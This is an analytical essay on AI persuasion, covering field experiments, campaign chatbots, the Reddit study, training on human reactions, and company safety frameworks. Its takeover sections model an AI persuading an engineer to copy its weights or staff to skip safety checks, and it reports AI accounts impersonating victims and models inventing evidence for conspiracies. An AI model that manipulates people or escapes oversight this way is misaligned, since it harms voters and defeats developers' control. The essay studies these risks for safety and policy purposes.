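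Some of the remaining gap may be due to forgetting. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had seen the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among those who had talked about a suitable subject in the last 24 hours, the effect on people reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice as large. But these people chose what to talk about, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

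The arguments were also short, and they reached people who had come for help with something else. Hearing more of them didn't seem to make people change their opinions more. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no further.

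In a separate survey experiment, both models were persuasive enough to change people's views of basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation. A more persuasive model would still have had few openings to change people's minds on the platform, and most political subjects offer even fewer. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations there, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. On Claude, conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51% of American use in the last week of September 2026.

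Arguing more often might also drive users away. People with the covert assistant rated it slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. They didn't measurably use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

The experiment may understate how persuasive such an assistant could be, because nobody had trained this one to persuade and an operator willing to be less subtle could make it argue more forcefully. It may also overstate the effect on better-known issues, where opinions would probably have been harder to shift.

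### How long the effects last

In the Levers experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so a 10.6pp effect in early October would shrink to about 4pp by early November. The follow-up doesn't show whether the extra persuasion from a reward model would fade at a different rate.

In other tests, the effects persisted to varying degrees. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, the effects had shrunk substantially after five to ten months.

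Votes are also harder to move than opinions on policy. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 American adults talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which is more than a typical campaign ad achieves but far less than the 10 points or so that chatbots achieve on policy. Many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

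### Did AI persuasion show up in the 2026 midterms?

If AI is this persuasive, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) looks for them in the American midterm elections and in foreign influence operations and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing from AI ads should have helped Republicans.

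Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the same spending total, but its 90% is the Republican share of the ads, not of the money. The difference probably doesn't matter much, because the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had found by early September that most of the spending was pro-Republican too.

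A bigger difficulty is that the definition of an AI ad can be broad. The Wesleyan Media Project includes any ad made or enhanced with AI tools, so a human-written attack with an AI-made picture would qualify, even though it is a poor test of AI's ability to argue. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI ads.

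The election result can't reveal an effect of plausible size either. In the Senate simulation described earlier, ordinary advertising cost $200 per vote gained. At that price, $187 million buys 935,000 votes, or less than 1% of the total if 110 million people voted. But campaigns would have spent much of that money on ads anyway, so only the improvement over ordinary ads, if any, is due to AI. If AI made the ads 20% more effective, it would have added 187,000 votes, about 0.2% of the total.

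Polls miss by much more than that in a normal year. The typical miss since 1998 is about 2.8 points in either direction, according to Morris (2026) in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. In 2026, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, and Morris attributes most of that miss to pollsters' wrong guesses about who would vote. Polls measure current opinions, so if a September ad changed someone's mind, the change would already show up in an October poll.

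Morris provides a better test by comparing how people said in mid-October that they would vote with how similar people actually voted. In the poll, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who were certain to vote backed Democrats for the House. In a survey of people who voted, the figure was 7%. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign of a large late swing. Tadepalli is therefore probably right that AI did not transform the election, although this comparison could not have detected a swing of a few tenths of a point.

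### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns did use AI to talk with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters, answer their questions, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Tadepalli, citing this report, says that in one campaign 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That would be two or three long conversations for every thousand targeted voters.

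Other campaigns had similar reply rates. In a Wisconsin court race, a chatbot texted more than 1.1 million voters and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a texting firm gives a higher rate of 5 to 10%, but also mentions 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one conversation per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if the firm texted each person several times.

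These rates show that few voters talked to the chatbots, but finding out whether the chatbots persuaded those who did would require a control group.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is now harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably goes on getting people to read them, which supports Simon's argument.

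### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have strong motives to use persuasive AI and fewer scruples about it. Yet Tadepalli says none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads. Several operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Those operations failed to find an audience, so they are weak evidence of what AI could do with one. The report dates from 2024, before the newer models in the persuasion experiments existed. Investigators are also more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones, so the known cases may make AI propaganda look weaker than it is. The same problem weakens Tadepalli's further point that obvious bot accounts on social media don't seem to convince anyone, because people can't judge the effect of accounts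 they take for human.

### The Reddit experiment

Linch (2026) reaches a similar view to Tadepalli's in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch ranks current AI between the median person and the median professional persuader. The laboratory evidence suggests a higher ranking, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beats elite debaters, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside experiments.

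The disagreement with the laboratory results is partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes attracting attention, building relationships and shaping public opinion, as well as arguing. A champion debater who can't get anyone to listen would score poorly on this broader measure.

Linch also discusses an experiment that points the other way. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who finds a comment convincing awards it a "delta". The researchers dropped the study after a backlash, but an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, gives these results:

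| Who wrote the comments | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 2.7% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also had a guess at the poster's age, politics and other traits | 18.0% |
| AI trained on past comments that had won a delta | 9.0% |

Linch cites the experiment as evidence that laboratory tests may understate what models can do. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and these scored higher than about 78% of human ones. In the live experiment, the AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users. The accounts also lied, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Linch considers this more realistic than an ethical experiment, since someone using AI to cause serious harm would lie too.

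The effect may be smaller than reported. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because the posts were later deleted, which left 478. If the deletion rate was the same in every group and each deleted post counts as a failure, the success rates of the two best versions fall to about 8%, which is still three times the human rate.

The human comparison was not random either, since it included anyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made, while the AI drafted 16 comments each time and another AI chose the best. The researchers also skipped posts that required recent knowledge. A delta is a public acknowledgement of a good point, which may reflect a large or very small change of mind. OpenAI's percentile came from ratings of quality, so the gap between the 78th and 98th percentiles doesn't measure how much laboratory tests understate persuasiveness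 in everyday use.

The experiment took place in the real world, but the most important limitation in applying its results to elections is the forum it used. Everyone who posts there has asked strangers to argue with them and is waiting for replies, so getting their attention is easy, which is true of few websites.

It also includes a rare field test of a model trained on people's reactions, and that model's group did worst of the three. This is weak evidence against feedback in general, because the model learned to copy successful comments, a method that also added little in the Levers experiments. The model was also a version of GPT-4o, while the other two groups used a mixture of three models, so the groups differed in more than training.

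### Which route would get more people talking?

When a campaign contacts many people and few respond, its average effect is:

effect per person contacted = share who take part × effect on those who do

Suppose 1.7% of voters reply to a chatbot and it moves them by 10.6pp, as the leading models of early 2025 did. This assumption is generous, since most replies don't lead to a long conversation. The table applies the gains from earlier sections to this scenario.

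| Change | Effect per person contacted |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18pp |
| A reward model chooses the replies (+0.63pp) | 0.19pp |
| Ten times the computation (+1.59pp) | 0.21pp |
| Twice as many people reply | 0.36pp |

A tenfold increase in computation makes each conversation 15% more persuasive, so raising the reply rate by 15% would have the same overall effect. Feedback seems well suited to raising the reply rate because replies are easy to count. A campaign needs about 32,000 people per message to detect a rise in that rate from 1.7% to 2.0%, according to the sample-size formula. The Wisconsin campaign texted enough voters to compare more than 30 opening messages with that precision, without paying anyone to answer a survey.

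The advertising results give a rough idea of what such training could achieve. Meta's ad writer raised clicks by 6.7%. The same gain in replies would fall short of 15%.

More replies help a campaign only if the right people send them, and a chatbot rewarded for replies may end up writing messages that attract loyal supporters or people who want an argument. Some evidence also supports the earlier worry that rewarding approval makes an assistant argue less. When Velez and colleagues used a model of user preferences to score replies to the same opening messages, the covert assistant's replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones.

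Greater capability could also bring in an audience by making an assistant so useful that people choose to consult it. Voters have begun to consult assistants about elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one who was torn over the election for mayor and asked Claude, which advised a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Users start these conversations themselves, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people. A more capable assistant might also find more natural points at which to introduce an argument and earn more trust. In the eight-week experiment, covert arguments had a larger effect on people who trusted the platform beforehand (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance.

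Nobody has shown that training on live reactions or scaling gets more people into persuasive conversations. Most of the field evidence comes from systems that weren't trained on audience reactions. The covert assistant had only instructions, and the company Convos builds campaign chatbots from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). The weak results of these systems therefore don't show that a system trained on live reactions would also fail.

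A campaign could test such a system cheaply by measuring separately whether voters reply and whether the conversation changes their opinions. It could first send voters randomly chosen opening messages and count the replies to each. It could then randomly assign those who reply to either a persuasive conversation or one about something else, and ask both groups for their opinions afterwards. Detecting a 10pp effect among people who reply takes about 100 people per group. Averaged over everyone contacted, the same effect would be 0.18pp, and detecting it would take about 300,000 people per group.

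## Which route carries the larger risk?

Which route carries the larger risk depends on the type of harm. Tadepalli warns that AI could change enough people's minds to threaten elections and democratic institutions, or could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world by itself. The first harm, mass influence, also includes influence over what people buy. It depends on the average change in opinion, so an average shift of half a point across ten million people is valuable regardless of which people moved. The second requires an AI to persuade particular people, such as an engineer who can copy a model's weights or an executive who decides when to release one, and shifting their opinions by ten points achieves nothing if they still refuse to act.

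Training on live human reactions seems to pose the larger risk of mass influence, while scaling general capability seems to pose the larger risk of AI winning over a few key people. This is a judgement, because no experiment has compared the two routes on either harm.

### Persuasion as a step towards takeover

In December 2026, Linch set out the case for worrying about superhuman persuasion in five steps:

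1. AI persuasion is within the human range today.
2. It could go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion is a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.
4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover. People who believe false things would cope worse with the arrival of superhuman AI, or could become attached to preferences that they would have rejected on reflection.
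5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counter it.

Linch's examples of superhuman persuasion are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, rather than hypnosis. The definition includes changing what people expect others to do, which has little in common with shifting someone's answer on a survey slider. A general who believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and if enough generals reason this way, the belief comes true.

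The second step is hard to establish. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI may take much longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics. Persuading others has long helped people to reproduce, so evolution has probably made people better at it than at mathematics by a wide margin. But the post also casts doubt on this reasoning, because language models already write good arguments for the Supreme Court.

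A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* questions the third step, asking what catastrophic idea an AI would convince people of that human advisers would not have talked them into anyway. The commenter also expects developers to control what their models say on the biggest issues, such as whether AIs are misaligned. One possible answer is that the AI wouldn't need to convince anyone of anything strange. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that control of a company like OpenAI would give a power-seeking AI vast leverage. Persuading a few of its staff to skip a safety check might be enough.

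Most of Linch's article predates the November report by the evaluator METR that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research, and leans towards seeing a pause in AI development as the higher priority. If research automation comes first, persuasion is somewhat less important as an early route to takeover, since an AI that already does a company's research has less need to gain influence by persuading people.

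### The case for feedback

Levers found that a reward model made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The rest of this case is an inference from the low cost of such training and from who already has the data.

Anyone can download a model of that size and run it where no company can monitor it. It would also fall below legal thresholds based on training computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models above 10²⁶. Training the small Llama model took about 7 × 10²³ operations.

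Persuasion training would barely change that total. If each of the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model contained 3,000 tokens, training the Llama model once on all of them would take:

6 × 8 billion parameters × 169 million tokens ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used in the original training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Training a model to persuade could use thousands of times less computation than that threshold.

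Mass influence also suits learning by trial and error. A failed ad costs little, the audience forgets it, and the next one can be better. Platforms such as Meta already have billions of recorded reactions to learn from.

The case has two weak points. A version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, so a group with only small models might get worse results. Computation limits are also becoming a poor guide to the scale route, because better training methods now produce more capable models from the same computation. If the limits miss both routes, they don't show that one is more dangerous than the other.

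### The case for scale

An AI that wants an engineer to copy its weights may get only one attempt. If the engineer reports the conversation, the company investigates, and the AI never gets to use what it learned. No experiment has tested this, but invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose each approach to an employee has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance that the employee reports it, and that one report ends the whole attempt. However many employees the AI approaches, its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is at most:

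0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 17%

If nobody reported anything, fifty approaches with a 2% success rate would succeed at least once 64% of the time. When targets can report an approach, the chance of succeeding before being exposed is 17%, and doubling the success rate to 4% would raise it to 29%. The risk of exposure makes skill on the first approach valuable and removes most of the benefit of practising on real targets.

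Even a patient AI would have too few targets to learn from. Detecting a 10-percentage-point change of opinion takes about 35 people in each of two groups under good conditions, and there are not 70 heads of AI companies similar enough to stand in for one another. The AI would have to work out from general knowledge what a particular person wants and how they would react.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives another reason to expect general intelligence to matter. The easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that is in their interests and show them true evidence for it. Binder compares this to a financial market maker, who profits by enabling trades that benefit both sides. A very intelligent AI could find many actions that benefit both its target and itself. It might offer a minister a plan that would cut hospital waiting times and also give the AI access to government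 systems. Training on survey responses would do little to teach a model to devise such a plan.

This case holds only if general ability carries over to dealing with people, and a model that excels at mathematics could still misjudge an executive. Tadepalli treats this carryover as an open question because most recent progress has come on tasks with checkable answers.

It also depends on the AI having few chances to learn about its target. But an executive who consults an assistant every day gives it thousands of reactions, and the assistant could earn trust for months before recommending anything harmful. The commenter who doubts the takeover argument similarly worries about whether people can build trustworthy AI advisers for a time when they can no longer follow events and have to defer to those advisers. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that people respond to persuasion in broadly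 similar ways, lessons from ordinary users might also help an AI persuade executives.

### Who can use each route?

Most people who want to persuade with AI will never train a frontier model, but they can rent one. They differ more in their access to live human reactions than in their access to models.

| Group | Access to capable models | Access to reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Build the strongest | Conversations with their own users |
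| Ad platforms | Build or rent | Clicks and purchases by the billion, plus brand surveys |
| Campaigns | Rent | Replies to texts, and surveys they pay for |
| States | Rent, run open models or build their own | Paid surveys, and in some countries data from domestic platforms |
| Small groups | Rent or run open models | A few thousand paid participants, or the people they target |

A campaign or foreign government that uses a commercial model leaves records with the provider, which can close its account. An operator who trains an open model avoids this oversight but gets a less capable model. Training on human reactions could make up part of the difference, which makes it especially useful to operators who want to hide what they are doing.

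A small gang of fraudsters can't afford a large opinion survey, but it doesn't need one because it can see who sends money. Payment is the outcome it wants, so it doesn't have to rely on a proxy that could stop tracking that outcome. It also has no ethics board to restrict its experiments. But successes are rare, and a gang with a few hundred victims would learn slowly. A state that tolerated or ran many such operations could pool their records to learn faster.

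### An assistant with both

A company with a popular frontier assistant could take both routes, because it already has a highly capable model and users who come to it for help. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If a service of that size asked one user in a thousand for an opinion before and after a conversation, it would collect 500,000 measured conversations a week, nearly nine times the data behind the Levers reward model. The company could retrain the assistant on the results and measure again as often as it liked.

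It might do this for ordinary commercial reasons, such as selling more of the products its assistant recommends. It could even do so by accident, as user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic though no one at OpenAI wanted that. The same assistant might also advise ministers and the staff of AI companies, so it could use habits learned from shoppers on the few people who matter most for the second harm.

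The covertly biased assistant in the eight-week experiment had a small effect, which is somewhat reassuring. But people ask assistants about products, health and money far more often than about basic income, so a company would have many more chances to steer what they buy than how they vote.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish rules for handling the most severe risks from their models, and they treat persuasion differently.

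In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the safeguards the company must have before it releases a dangerous model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects as unconvincing the company's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", which cover only certain severe harms. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism bears directly on feedback because persuasion training is a kind of fine-tuning.

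In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet Californian and European requirements. It does list harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations. It defines three levels of capability for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, which depend on what people do with a model, but OpenAI can't monitor a model that someone else runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after its Astra model neared a critical level of hacking ability, so that framework's treatment of persuasion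 may change.

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and a representative told Axios that its tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes one such method, in which researchers measure people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model told to steer them, or a model with no explicit instruction to do so. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes and behaviour again.

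Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold at a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model's weights, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

Google also checks versions of a model at the end of a post-training run to see whether the model has improved enough to need a full reassessment. Of the three companies' commitments, this comes closest to a test after persuasion training. But the check uses measures such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and training on people's reactions could make a model more persuasive without raising those scores. Google may run lighter versions of its risk tests at the same point, which would help if they covered manipulation.

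Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for persuasion. The policy covers manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do, for example to the people or evidence Anthropic relies on to judge the model's safety. Anthropic says its usage policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns.

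Anthropic's policy therefore covers part of the second harm, while Google's threshold and OpenAI's newer document focus on misuse, which includes mass influence. None of these documents binds a group that trains an open model on its own.

### What European law covers

The EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, regardless of the model's size or how it was trained. The ban applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

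Because the ban has no computation threshold, it can reach a small model trained on reactions. But its conditions exclude many cases. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that wins people over with facts would be persuading them, so the ban would not apply. Under the Act's preamble, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself either. Even covert steering like that in the e-book experiment might be legal, because a regulator would struggle to show that readers of free books suffered significant harm.

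Intent is hard to prove with an optimizer, because it can learn to deceive people without being told to. The ban covers effects as well as aims, but a regulator would still have to show that the system's techniques were manipulative and that they changed people's decisions. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which could leave some state operations outside the ban.

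### Would an instruction to be accurate help?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler safeguard in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The researchers used no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

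| Model arguing for the theory | Change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect by about three-fifths. It did not significantly reduce the model's persuasiveness when arguing against the theories, which lowered belief by 11 to 13 points in all three GPT-4o experiments. This comparison is between experiments with separately recruited participants, so it is a little less reliable than a randomized one, but the difference is large.

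The last four models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini and was at least as persuasive, which fits the Levers finding that false claims do not make a model persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so a developer can build a similar safeguard into a capable model.

Costello and colleagues attribute the drop for GPT-4o largely to the model failing to argue its side, but by their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered slightly more. In 15% of the conversations the model didn't promote the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model's arguments raised belief by about 7.6 points, which is 64% of their earlier effect. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4.3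 points of the 7.3-point drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory account for the other 3.

The researchers did not train a model on changes of belief, so the effect of such training on the safeguard has to be inferred. The changes of side would probably disappear first, because a conversation that moves someone 14 points the wrong way gets one of the lowest possible rewards and the model would learn to avoid it. Even if every claim stayed accurate, the effect would return to about 7.6 points.

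Training could then make the accurate arguments more misleading by teaching the model to pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them. When standard GPT-4o argued for the theories, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points. A fact-checker that examined each claim separately would find little wrong with such a conversation, so adding its score to the reward would not solve the problem.

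The training method probably also matters. A reward model that only chooses among drafts can't add a false claim that wasn't already in one of them, so the instruction still limits what people see. Training that changes the model's weights can make it stop following such an instruction, as happened in most of El and Zou's tests. And an operator who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out, or remove a model's safeguards with further training, as the researchers did for their first experiment.

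Beliefs that people acquired this way were easy to correct. In the first experiment, after a second conversation rebutting the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But that conversation immediately followed the first, and in it people were told that the AI had misled them. Someone who talks to a propagandist's chatbot gets no such warning, and if the chatbot made only true claims, there would be no false ones to rebut.

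The accuracy experiment had 818 participants. Repeating it with a model trained on changes of belief would show how much of the protection remains. At $5 per participant, this would cost about $4,000, plus the cost of training the model.
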